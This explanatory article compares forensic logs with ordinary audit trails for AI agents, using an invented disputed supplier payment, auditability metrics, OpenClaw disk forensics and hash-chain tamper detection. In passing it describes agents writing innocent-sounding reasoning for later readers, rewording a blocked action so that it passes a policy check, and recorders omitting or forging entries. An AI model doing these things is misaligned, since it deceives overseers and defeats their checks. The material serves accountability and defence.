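# Forensic Logging and Ordinary Audit Trails for Autonomous AI Agents

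## How does a forensic log differ from an ordinary audit trail?

An audit trail is a chronological record of who did what on a computer system, and when. Organisations keep one for accountability and routine review. A forensic log records much of the same information, but its designers expect disputes, so an investigator who distrusts the log's keeper should still be able to test the record and reconstruct events from it. The difference matters more now that AI agents do things that people later argue about, such as sending payments and changing databases.

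An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses the next action. The model only produces output such as text, which a surrounding program, the harness, turns into action. For example, when the model outputs a request to look up an invoice, the harness passes the request to the relevant software and returns the reply to the model. A tool call is one such request, with its inputs and result. An external system is anything outside the harness that the agent can read or change, such as a bank, a code repository or a website. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent.

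The harness usually also writes the transcript, the record of the run. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearsay* that an auditor who arrives later has only this record to go on. They examined sixteen software frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Most operators therefore get an ordinary record unless they arrange for something else.

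### A disputed payment

In an invented case, a manufacturer uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. At 10:41 on 3 March, the agent changes one supplier's bank details. At 10:47, it pays that supplier's $48,000 invoice into the new account. Three weeks later, the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid and says it never asked for the change. The manufacturer opens the transcript and finds an email requesting the change.

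Several explanations fit these facts. A fraudster may have forged the email, or broken into the supplier's mailbox and sent it from there. The supplier may have sent it, and someone there is mistaken or lying. The agent may have misread a message about a different supplier. Or an employee of the manufacturer may have invented the email and added it to the transcript afterwards to hide an error or a theft. Who bears the loss could depend on which explanation is true, so each party has a reason to doubt the other's records.

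In its computer security handbook's chapter on audit trails, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that an event record include when the event occurred, the user ID, the command or program, and the result. NIST's *Audit Trails* adds that a command's parameters are useful too. An ordinary audit trail could meet the handbook's recommendation for the payment with two short lines. The table compares those lines with the contents of a forensic log.

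| Question | Ordinary audit trail | Forensic log |
|---|---|---|
| Which account acted, and when? | The agent's account name, 10:41 and 10:47 | The same, plus the run number, the versions of model and harness, and the bank's own timestamp |
| What exactly changed? | "Supplier bank details: update, success" | Old and new account numbers, the full tool call and the database's reply |
| What had the agent read beforehand? | No entry | The email as the mail server received it, with its routing information, and the rest of the model's input |
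| Who approved the change? | A name, or "automatic" | The name, what that person saw on the screen, and the version of the rule that applied |
| Did the money leave? | "Payment: create, success" | The bank's confirmation and reference number |
| Has anyone altered the record since? | No means of checking | Fingerprints of the log that an outside party has held since 3 March |
| Is anything missing? | No means of checking | Numbered entries, and a second account to compare with the first |

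Real products resemble the middle column, with some additions. The audit log for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, records a date, a user, an operation and a result status. For a conversation with an agent, it contains an identifier that points to the text, which is stored separately. Microsoft's broader log for its Copilot assistants has more detail, including references to the files and emails the AI opened and fields for the agent and model versions.

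The middle column is enough for the manufacturer's finance manager on an ordinary day. It shows which account made the change, when it did so, and that the payment went through, but it doesn't help an investigator choose between the competing explanations. An investigator can use the right-hand column to start ruling some of them out. If a recorder outside the harness captured the email on its way to the model before 10:41, nobody invented the email three weeks later. If the mail server's copy came from a domain one letter away from the supplier's, the email was probably forged.

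Even then, the manufacturer's log does not show a break-in at the supplier's mailbox, because the traces of it are at the supplier. The log can show that the email came before the change of bank details, but an investigator has to judge from context whether the email caused the change.

### Whom the reader has to trust

The forensic log in the right-hand column is more detailed, and that detail matters, but the main difference is whom the reader must trust. Even if the manufacturer stored every word of the run and gave it all to the supplier, the supplier would still be reading the manufacturer's account of its own conduct.

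Dai and colleagues call a record "hearsay" if only its own writer backs it up, and "evidentiary" if someone who was not there can check it without trusting its writer. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) write that "the record is produced by the suspects". They consider three kinds of suspect: an outside attacker who feeds an agent malicious content, an agent that gives innocent-sounding reasons for its actions because it knows someone will later reconstruct its behaviour, and a recorder that colludes by leaving out or inventing entries.

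Computer security researchers have long distrusted the keepers of logs. Schneier and Kelsey studied how to keep sensitive logs on an untrusted machine that an attacker might capture. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, went further and treated the logger, the log's sole author, as untrusted from the start. Their adversaries include insiders with high-level access who want to act off the record or rewrite the history. Crosby and Wallach thought it might be impossible to stop these insiders from altering a log, so they aimed to guarantee that an auditor could detect the alteration.

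With an ordinary audit trail, the supplier in the payment case has to trust that the manufacturer's harness recorded what happened, that nobody with administrator access has edited the file, and that the manufacturer has handed over all of it. Any of these assumptions can be false without anyone acting in bad faith. Microsoft, for instance, lets an administrator switch off the audit log for the whole organisation and set the retention of message text to zero days, and an operator might do either to protect privacy or cut costs.

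A forensic log replaces that single act of trust with smaller amounts of trust in several parties who are unlikely to be lying together. The bank has its own entry for the $48,000. A witness outside the operator's control has periodically stored the log's length and latest fingerprint. An independent recorder, running outside the harness, has kept its own account of the traffic. Sardianos and colleagues argue that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder from inside one organisation. The best available result is a visible inconsistency between that organisation's records and someone else's.

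A forensic log still requires some trust. Crosby and Wallach have to assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also have to trust whoever submits an event to behave properly at the moment of submission, since a malicious participant could submit bad data and the log would preserve it. Someone must also examine the log, because tampering goes undetected if no one checks, however good the cryptography.

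The two kinds of record compare as follows.

| | Ordinary audit trail | Forensic log |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Accountability, routine review, finding faults | Settling a dispute about what happened |
| Reader | The operator's own managers, administrators and auditors | An outside investigator, an opposing party, an insurer, a court |
| Assumed adversary | A misbehaving user or an intruder; the keeper is honest | Anyone with a motive to falsify, including the operator, the harness and the agent |
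| Detail | Time, identity, operation, result | Also exact inputs and outputs, material the agent read, versions, approvals, replies from external systems |
| Integrity | Access controls, sometimes a checksum or signature that the operator computes | Tamper-evident storage, with fingerprints in outside hands |
| Completeness | The reader takes it on trust | The reader can search for gaps |
| Retention | House policy and storage cost decide | Long enough for the harm to surface and the dispute to end |
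| Cost | Low, and often part of the software | Higher: more storage, a second recorder, an outside party, more sensitive data to protect |

The left-hand column oversimplifies in one respect, because keepers of ordinary audit trails do worry about tampering. NIST warns that intruders may try to edit the records to cover their tracks. It recommends digital signatures or write-once storage, and suggests that a trail which may become legal evidence could require daily printing and signing. But these measures are aimed mostly at intruders and users, and they assume that the organisation that holds the signing key and owns the printer is honest.

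An operator can lose a case without noticing if its logs expire before anyone needs them. Microsoft keeps the audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days. That would be long enough for a supplier who complains after three weeks, but not for a diversion of funds first discovered in the annual accounts.

Forensic logging may add little computing time. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that their own tool, which checks each tool call against policy before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storing full inputs and outputs for years, paying a party outside the company, and guarding a collection of other people's emails probably cost more than the computing, and the measurement excludes them. Some designs therefore limit where they apply the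 stricter logging. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, allows standard traces for low-risk operations and envisages tamper-evident storage for high-risk ones.

### What people mean by "audit trail"

Usage varies, and the same term can refer to either kind of record depending on the source. NIST's glossary alone gives several official definitions of *audit trail*. One requires only a record of who accessed a system and what operations they performed. Another requires enough detail to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around a transaction. Neither mentions protection against tampering. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for the payment card industry, uses nearly the same wording as the second but requires the trail to be "independently verifiable".

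Writers on AI tend to use stricter definitions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, include tamper evidence in their definition of an audit trail. TechTarget's trade article *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* calls for AI audit logs to be immutable when they are used for compliance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for evidence that is complete, tamper-evident and usable even when parts are missing, so a log stream merely tagged for compliance does not qualify. *NovaFabric* (2026) calls evidence "audit-grade" if it is tamper-evident and does not depend on any one vendor, an investigator can replay it, and its holder can redact it and share it with an auditor.

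Here, an "audit trail" is any chronological record of who did what and when, whether or not anyone has protected it. A "forensic log" is a record that a distrustful investigator can test and use to reconstruct events. Tamper evidence alone does not make an audit trail a forensic log. For example, the demonstration software that Ojewale and colleagues built stores events in a file as a hash chain, in which each record contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. But an operator who holds the only copy can rewrite the file and compute a new chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stronger versions with signatures and an outside timestamping service, but even those protect only what someone recorded.

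### Accountability, auditability and auditing

An ordinary audit trail is the weaker kind of record, but it is still useful and contains some information that a forensic log of a single run cannot replace. Ojewale and colleagues, who focus on accountability inside organisations, describe an audit trail that covers a language model's whole life, from the choice of base model through training, testing and deployment to monitoring. It records technical events and people's decisions, including approvals, waivers of controls and formal statements that a requirement is met. Each decision is recorded with the name of the person who made it, the reasons and any limits on its scope. Ojewale and colleagues prefer to log metadata rather than raw text, to protect privacy.

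For the $48,000 payment, such a trail would show who allowed the agent to edit bank details without a second person's review, and which version was running on 3 March. The supplier's lawyer would ask about both. But Nian and colleagues observe that this trail covers the model's lifecycle, not what happens during a run. It records events such as the start of a training job or a completed deployment, but not tool calls, retries or work that one agent hands to another.

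Their own paper separates three words that people often use interchangeably:

- Accountability is what the other two serve. It exists when an auditor can tell whether the system kept to its policy and, if it broke the policy, who or what was responsible.
- Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
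- Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

If the system was not auditable on 3 March, accountability may be impossible even if the manufacturer hires the best auditors in the country after the complaint arrives.

Nian and colleagues write an auditor's defensible verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under examination, c is its context, ν is the finding (complied or violated), r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. Each element has its own condition, and these five conditions are the dimensions of auditability.

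- **Action recoverability: what happened?** An entry can exist and still be useless. "Bank details updated", without the old and new account numbers, covers the action but does not let anyone recover it.
- **Lifecycle coverage: in what context?** Perhaps a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt to change the details and a reworded second attempt went through. A log of successful actions alone would make that look like a clean run.
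- **Policy checkability: can an auditor decide whether the action complied?**
- **Responsibility attribution: who was responsible?** The chain may run from a user through an agent, a borrowed software component and a tool to an outside service, and many logs identify only the last link.
- **Evidence integrity: can an auditor trust the evidence?** Nian and colleagues grade this from level 0, where anyone can change entries undetected, through append-only and hash-chained records to level 3, where digital signatures let a third party verify the record.

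Checking a policy against the record can show that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the question is undecidable, meaning that no auditor could answer it from the log. Suppose the manufacturer's policy requires a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details. If the log has no field for such calls, no auditor can tell from it whether the agent followed the policy, on 3 March or any other day. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy depends on a field that is absent from every relevant record, the result is undecidable, however many events the log contains. The proof is short and they say the result is not deep, but it does mean that an operator should write the policies down before designing the log.

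The other four dimensions depend on integrity, because an auditor can't rely on any of them if someone may have edited the record. Actions and context together make policy checks possible. The paper defends the list with an informal argument and acknowledges that it has no formal proof that the list is complete.

A system that scores well on all five dimensions does not necessarily have a forensic log. Sardianos and colleagues object that this line of work assumes events are recorded truthfully at capture, the moment they enter the record. A signature at level 3 proves who signed an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but a harness can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. The lifecycle dimension has a related weakness. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from a step that nobody recorded. This is a nuisance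 in routine review, but it may decide the supplier's case, because the manufacturer's defence could rest on the claim that the agent never received a warning that is missing from the log. The five dimensions are better read as requirements for any serious record, and a forensic log also needs a way to check the recorder.

### Forensic readiness

Most of what sets a forensic log apart has to be in place before anything goes wrong. In 2001, John Tan of the security firm @stake introduced the term "forensic readiness" for this kind of preparation. *Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) gives it two objectives, which are to maximise an environment's ability to collect credible digital evidence and to minimise the cost of forensics during an incident.

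Tan's argument about cost came from a contest he had helped to judge. Thirteen participants received copies of the disk from a compromised computer and had to work out what had happened. The intruders had spent about two hours on the machine, and the analysis took an average of 40 billable hours, not counting the time spent copying the disk or repairing the system. Tan estimated that a good lead, such as the time of an alarm from another device, could halve an 80-hour investigation.

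Much of Tan's advice carries over to agents with little change. He wrote that "what is not logged is lost", but conceded that a company that logs everything ends up with an unmanageable mess. He recommended keeping copies of logs on a different machine from the one under attack, synchronising clocks, and confirming findings with several sources. He also saw value in having an independent third party hold copies, but noted that it would then hold sensitive data and become a target itself.

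According to Sardianos and colleagues, forensic readiness has not yet been extended to systems of agents. Agents also pose a difficulty that Tan's servers did not, because they can reason about the observer. As part of a remedy, Sardianos and colleagues propose that the operator publish a signed statement before the system starts work. The statement lists which channels the operator will record, which ones it knows it will miss, and how long it will keep the records. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. If the email from 3 March was missing, for example, the supplier could check the statement to see whether the manufacturer had committed to keeping incoming emails.

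An operator can test its readiness with little effort. Infosecurity Magazine suggests picking one consequential action that a live agent took in the past week, then trying to establish, from existing records alone, who the agent was, what it was allowed to do, why the action was permitted, what influenced it and in what order things happened. The manufacturer could have started with any change to a supplier's bank details.

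## What must be recorded to reconstruct an agent's action?

To reconstruct the change of bank details at 10:41, an investigator needs to know what input the model received, what the agent did, and whether anyone had authorized it. Each of these requires several kinds of evidence, none of which can replace the others.

### What the model had in front of it

The model's full input is everything the harness sent it before the model requested the change: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier tool calls, and any notes saved from previous runs. Without this input, an investigator can't tell what could have prompted the change. It may have been the supplier's email, or hidden text in an attachment containing an instruction to skip the usual checks. The mail server's copy of the email shows what arrived at the company,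 but the harness may have shortened the message before passing it to the model.

Agents also fetch documents themselves, such as the manufacturer's rules on supplier changes. If the record lacks the text and source of those rules, nobody can tell whether the agent disobeyed the right rule or followed an outdated one. Recording only the file name is not enough if someone has edited the file since the agent read it.

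The versions and settings of the model and harness show whether the agent that made the change was the one the manufacturer had tested. An operator may request a model by a general name and get a particular dated version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard field names for monitoring AI software, therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response.

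### What the agent did

The exact inputs and results of each tool call show the most basic facts in the dispute, which are the account number the agent replaced and what it entered instead. The database's own reply should also be recorded, because a harness might write "success" when the database has only accepted a request that it later rejects.

Records of blocked attempts and retries let investigators tell whether the change at 10:41 was routine or a reworded retry of an action that a policy check had already stopped.

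If one agent hands work to another, the investigator also needs the chain of delegation to find out who started the task, because the database may record only the last agent in the chain. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) found that when an agent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a "user". An investigator who didn't know this might blame a person for an agent's instructions.

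Finally, the clocks have to agree. Suppose an approval app records an employee's consent at 10:40 and the harness records the change at 10:41. If the harness's clock was two minutes fast, the change actually happened at 10:39, before the approval. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a logging format proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It requires synchronised clocks and an alert if one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds.

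### Whether anyone had allowed it

Three further kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. Permissions determine what the agent could do, a policy decision is the result of an automatic check on a particular action, and an approval is a person's consent.

An investigator needs a record of the permissions in force at 10:41 to tell whether the agent acted within its authority or used access that someone should have revoked in February. Today's permissions are no substitute, because the manufacturer has probably tightened them since the complaint.

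Without a record of the policy decision, nobody can tell whether a check ran, which version of the rule it applied, or what it decided. It also matters when the harness wrote the entry. Sharif requires software to record a refusal before the action would have run, arguing that a refusal logged only afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft calls for two entries for any action that moves money or changes an outside system, one recording the authorisation beforehand and one recording the outcome.

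The record of a human approval must include the person's name, the time and a copy of what they saw. The copy matters because an employee who clicked "yes" on a screen that read "update supplier record?" may never have seen the supplier's new account number.

Even with all of this recorded, the investigator has to work out how the records connect. Nian and colleagues observe that a trace contains what each step did but not what it relied on. The log may contain both the email and an old note about the supplier's move to a new bank, with nothing to indicate which of them the agent relied on.

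### Measuring what is missing

*Auditable Agents*, the paper that proposed the five dimensions of auditability, also has measures for gaps of this kind. Nian and colleagues start from the "policy-relevant" actions of a run, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Two of the measures concern single actions:

- **Action coverage** is the share of policy-relevant actions about which the log preserves at least one field.
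- **Record fidelity** looks only at the actions that the log covers. For each one, it takes the fields needed to reconstruct the action's outside effect and works out what share of them the log preserves. It then averages these shares.

Suppose the run on 3 March had five relevant actions. The agent read the email, tried to change the bank details but was blocked, obtained an employee's approval, made the change, and paid the invoice. An ordinary audit trail records only the change and the payment, so action coverage is 2/5, or 0.4. Suppose reconstructing each action takes four fields: the operation, its time, its exact inputs and the external system's reply. If the trail's entries contain only the first two, record fidelity is 0.5.

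A log with the operation and time of all five actions, but no inputs or replies, would have perfect coverage and a fidelity of only 0.5. Averaging also hides which field is missing. A log with a fidelity of 0.95 could still be of little use to the supplier if the missing 5% includes the new account number.

Lifecycle phase coverage similarly measures the share of a run's phases that an auditor can identify from the log. A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of one kind, such as seeking approval. If the run's phases were reading, the blocked attempt, approval and execution, an auditor could identify one of the four from the ordinary trail, so coverage would be 0.25. A separate measure, gap burden, is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. Coverage doesn't capture this length, since a log with 90% of the phases might lack a single step or a thousand.

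All these measures need a count of what really happened, which nobody has in a dispute. An operator can calculate them in a rehearsal, where it scripts the run and so knows the true count. After an incident, an investigator could only estimate them by comparing the log with some other account of the same events. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, but they leave this as an open problem. They also give no guidance on what scores are good enough.

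### When nobody can tell whether a rule was broken

Missing fields matter most when someone tries to check the agent's conduct against a rule. Nian and colleagues limit their proposition about undecidable rules to "structural" policies, meaning rules a machine can check from recorded fields.

Let π be the rule and L the log. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide the rule, and S the set of steps whose records could help decide it. If S is not empty and some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning that the rule cannot be decided from the log. This follows because an auditor needs each field in F to appear in at least one of those records.

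For the rule "a change of bank details needs prior approval", F contains at least the change, its time, the approver, the change the approval covered, and the time of the approval. S contains the database update and the approval. The change took place at 10:41, and the result depends on what the log contains about the approval.

| Approval data in the log | Result |
|---|---|
| Approver, exact change approved, 10:39 | Complied |
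| Approver, exact change approved, 10:44 | Violated |
| Approver and exact change, but no time | Undecidable |
| Approver and 10:39, but not which change | Undecidable |
| No approval entry | Violated if the log is known to be complete, otherwise undecidable |

In the third row, the employee approved the change, but perhaps only after it had happened. In the fourth, the employee may have approved a different supplier's change. Logging any number of other events that day would not resolve either uncertainty. If the software never records approval times, its logs cannot show whether any change of bank details it has made was approved beforehand.

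The proposition gives a minimum condition, which a log can meet while still missing needed information. The condition pools fields across all the relevant steps, so if a designer lists the required field only as "time", the time of the database update satisfies it even when the approval has no recorded time. The designer has to list "time of approval" separately. The proposition also doesn't extend to rules that call for judgement, such as "don't act on suspicious emails", however good the records are.

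### How much can an investigator recover afterwards?

If the log is missing, some information may survive in the agents' output. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for teams of agents whose joint work ends up as one unattributed text, as when someone pastes it into a report.

Their method must be set up before the agents write the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one from a set of probabilities. The method gives each agent a secret key and slightly shifts its probabilities in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later slide a window along the text, score each stretch against each key, and find the points where the best-matching key changes.

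In the first experiment, teams of four to six agents worked in a star, chain or tree arrangement. The auditor attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent, while two language models using only the wording got less than a third right. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted so that each agent had its own key, reached 74–84%. The new method improved on them modestly here, but was much better at recovering the order in which agents followed one another.

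The second experiment is closer to an investigation. It used transcripts of failed runs for which it was known which agent caused the failure and at which step. Nian, Cao and colleagues damaged the transcripts in two ways and applied three procedures for finding the agent responsible, with and without the hidden signals. The table gives the range across the three procedures.

| Condition of the transcript | Named the right agent, no signals | Named the right agent, with signals |
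|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Boundaries between turns corrupted | 25–34% | 35–37% |

The signals made otherwise nearly useless transcripts somewhat more useful, but an investigator relying on them would still name the wrong agent about three times in four. Finding the decisive step was harder. With names removed, accuracy was 4–15% with the signals and 3–10% without them. Even with an intact transcript and no signals, the best procedure named the right agent only about half the time, so a complete log doesn't make diagnosis easy.

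The method also assumes that agents are honest and carry the signal from the start. Heavy rewriting degrades the signal, and the experiments didn't test attempts to remove or forge it. The researchers were testing their own method, and *Auditable Agents*, which has some of the same authors, relies on the same experiments.

In the supplier example, the method might show which agent wrote "bank details updated" in a summary, but it could not recover an account number that the text doesn't contain. Nian and colleagues note more generally that later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace, and that signing a log doesn't show it was unaltered before it was signed.

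### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Most investigators will start with whatever the software happened to save. Gruber and Hilgert studied what is saved by OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram, and can run commands, edit files and send emails. They read its source code, installed it on a virtual Linux computer, and copied the disk after each of a series of actions. By comparing successive copies, they could see which files each action had created or changed.

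OpenClaw left a lot of evidence, most of it in one hidden folder. The richest source was the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, and each tool call's inputs and result, with an identifier that links them. Messages from Telegram also include the sender's name and account number. Backup copies of the settings file show roughly how the owner had configured the agent at a given time. If the user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so the contents stay on the disk.

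OpenClaw also writes separate runtime logs, which record when each tool call started and ended. If a call appears there but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. However, when its logger starts, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. If a supplier complained after three weeks, the logs needed for that comparison would probably be gone.

Gruber and Hilgert could not establish exactly what input the model had received. OpenClaw assembles this input afresh from instructions, memory files and the conversation, and does not permanently store the result. An examiner can rebuild earlier versions of a memory file from the agent's own edits, which are in the transcript, but edits a person made in a text editor would not appear there. The list of tools available to the model at a given moment was also hard to determine, though an examiner could sometimes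 infer it from log entries written at about the same time.

If the manufacturer had used OpenClaw, its investigator would probably find the tool call that changed the bank details, with the new account number in it. The investigator might not be able to determine whether the model's input at 10:41 included a misleading note.

The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system and excludes network traffic and the computer's working memory. It's a good guide to what an ordinary installation leaves behind, but its experiments did not include an owner who deliberately falsifies the files.

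### Why not just run the agent again?

An investigator can often reproduce what ordinary software did by repeating the input, but this is much less reliable with agents. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control and still couldn't get OpenClaw to behave identically each time. A request for a reminder could lead it either to create a scheduled job or to edit a file of periodic tasks. An examiner who looked only for a scheduled job might conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

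They trace the variation to several sources. The model draws its words partly at random. The input OpenClaw assembles differs slightly between runs as memory files change. Outside services return different results at different times, and in the payment case the supplier's record already contains the new account number.

Some model providers accept a seed, a number that influences the model's random sampling. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result, so recording the seed helps to reproduce an output but doesn't guarantee it.

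Investigators therefore need to distinguish replaying a record from rerunning a model. An investigator can replay the stored outputs and tool results of 3 March in order, and they will be the same every time. Calling the model again is a new event and may produce a different output. If the agent changed the bank details in ninety of a hundred reruns with the original input, that would suggest the input was enough to cause the change. If it never changed them in the reruns, it may still have done so in the original run. Either way, the investigator still needs a record of what the model actually produced.

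### Does recorded reasoning show why the agent acted?

Many models write out some reasoning before they act. This reasoning may suggest a motive, but it isn't proof of one. In the payment case, for example, the transcript might say, "The supplier has sent new bank details, so I will update the record."

The passage may not be the model's full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves whatever the model's provider sends, and that providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries along with an encrypted version that the examiner can't read. They still found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models, insightful and comprehensive.

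Even the full text of a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. Gruber and Hilgert cite two studies from 2025, one by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, which found that reasoning models often fail to mention cues that shaped their answers. They also cite research from 2026 in which access to a model's full reasoning helped people understand and check its output in digital forensics tasks. The reasoning can therefore help an examiner follow how an answer came about, though it may be incomplete.

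This makes recorded reasoning a good source of leads for an investigator but weak proof of cause. If the passage quotes the email's new account number, that number was very probably in the model's input, and the investigator can look for it there. Hidden instructions in an attachment may have been present even if the passage doesn't mention them, so the investigator would have to check the input itself. HANSARD also warns that an agent that expects someone to read its reasoning may write an innocent version of it.

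### Two record formats compared

There is no settled standard for recording all this. Two of the more detailed attempts are Sharif's draft and the conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. Sharif's draft is for audit, and its entries form a hash chain. OpenTelemetry's conventions are mainly a shared vocabulary that lets tools from different vendors read each other's data.

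Neither is finished. The IETF has not adopted Sharif's draft, which its page lists as an individual submission. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and they still had no official release in late August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). The table uses the version from before the move.

| Evidence | Agent Audit Trail | OpenTelemetry |
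|---|---|---|
| Model's full input | Optional hash; raw text not allowed in the record | Full messages, off by default |
| Retrieved documents | No dedicated field | Identifiers and relevance scores, off by default |
| Model and configuration | Agent version required; model optional; configuration hash recommended | Model requested, if available; model that answered and settings recommended |
| Tool inputs and results | Hashes required | Full values, off by default |
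| Permissions | Trust level required; list of enabled tools recommended | List of tools available to the model, off by default |
| Policy decisions | Outcome required; rule and reasons for refusal optional | No field on model or tool calls |
| Human approvals | Fields for escalation and override, none for plain approval | No field on model or tool calls |
| Blocked attempts and retries | "Denied" outcome; no field linking a retry to it | Error type |
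| Delegation | Receiving agent, its trust level and a hash of the task | Operation name for invoking an agent |
| Time | Required, with clock rules; outside timestamp optional | Start and end of each operation |

A hash in this table is a short fingerprint computed from data. Anyone who has the data can compute the hash again and compare, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Sharif uses hashes to keep personal data out of the record. In the draft's own example, an agent makes a £500 payment, and the session log has six entries, including a sanctions check, a decision to approve the payment and the payment itself. An investigator cannot see in the log which account received the money, because the payment entry contains only a hash of the tool's inputs.

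If the operator kept the original inputs elsewhere, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that they are genuine. Otherwise, the investigator would have to guess the account number, rebuild the inputs exactly, and check whether the hash matched. The draft permits a separate store of raw data linked to the log, but doesn't require one.

OpenTelemetry has the reverse problem. Its fields can contain the whole input and the account number, but its conventions recommend that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are sensitive and bulky. A manufacturer that installed such software and kept the default settings would learn little more than that its agent had called a tool named something like "update_supplier". For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere and recording a reference to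 it, but they do not yet define a common form for that reference.

The two approaches could work together, with full content in a protected store and its hashes in a tamper-evident log, but proving approval would still be a problem. In Sharif's example, the entry marked "approve" is the agent's own decision, made with a confidence of 0.97 and no human involvement. Another IETF draft argues that auditing agents requires linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, which is close to what the rule on bank details needs. For now, a manufacturer that wants to prove prior approval would have to add its own fields for the approver, the exact change and the time. Sharif's draft allows for this, since it says software should preserve unrecognised fields in an entry's details.

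## How does tamper detection work, and what does it prove?

Even if the manufacturer's log has every field an investigator could want, including the approver's name and the new account number, the supplier can object that someone edited those fields after the complaint arrived. Tamper detection can answer that objection by showing that the entries and their order are the same as they were at some earlier moment, but it can't show that the entries were true then.

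### Chaining the records together

The fingerprints in a tamper-evident log come from a cryptographic hash function, H. SHA-256, a common choice, turns data of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

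Here rᵢ is the i-th record, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The log stores each record with its hash. For the disputed payment, a short log might have four records:

- r₁: the agent reads the email that asks for new bank details.
- r₂: at 10:41, the agent replaces the supplier's old account number with a new one.
- r₃: at 10:47, the agent pays $48,000 into the new account.
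- r₄: the bank confirms the payment.

To check record i, an auditor computes H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) from the stored values and compares the result with the stored hᵢ. If an employee changes the account number in r₂, producing r₂′, check 2 fails because H(h₁ ‖ r₂′) does not equal h₂. The employee can repair check 2 by replacing h₂ with a newly computed h₂′, but then check 3 fails because h₃ was computed from the old h₂. The table shows what happens as the employee continues down the chain.

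| What the employee replaces | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Last hash in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₂ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | h₄ |
| r₂ and h₂ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | h₄ |
| r₂, h₂ and h₃ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | h₄ |
| r₂, h₂, h₃ and h₄ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | h₄′ |

In the bottom row, every check inside the log passes even though the account number is wrong. The only trace of the edit is that the last hash is h₄′ instead of h₄, so detecting it requires a saved copy of h₄.

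The checks also depend on writing each record the same way every time. If a program saves the amount as 48000 one day and 48000.0 the next, or puts the fields in a different order, the hash changes even though nobody has tampered with the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a prototype log for AI agents, avoids these false alarms with a data format that allows only one way to write each record.

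### What a bare chain misses

The keeper of a log this size can recompute its hash chain in a fraction of a second, so the chain alone is weak evidence that the keeper hasn't altered the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, with a chained log and a function that finds the first broken link. The paper acknowledges that if someone with enough access rewrites the whole table, only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere will expose the change.

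Deleting records from the end is even easier, because no hash needs recomputing. If the employee deletes r₄ and h₄, the other three records still pass. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, includes a short tampering test on its own signed and chained log. The log's checks caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or inputs. They missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

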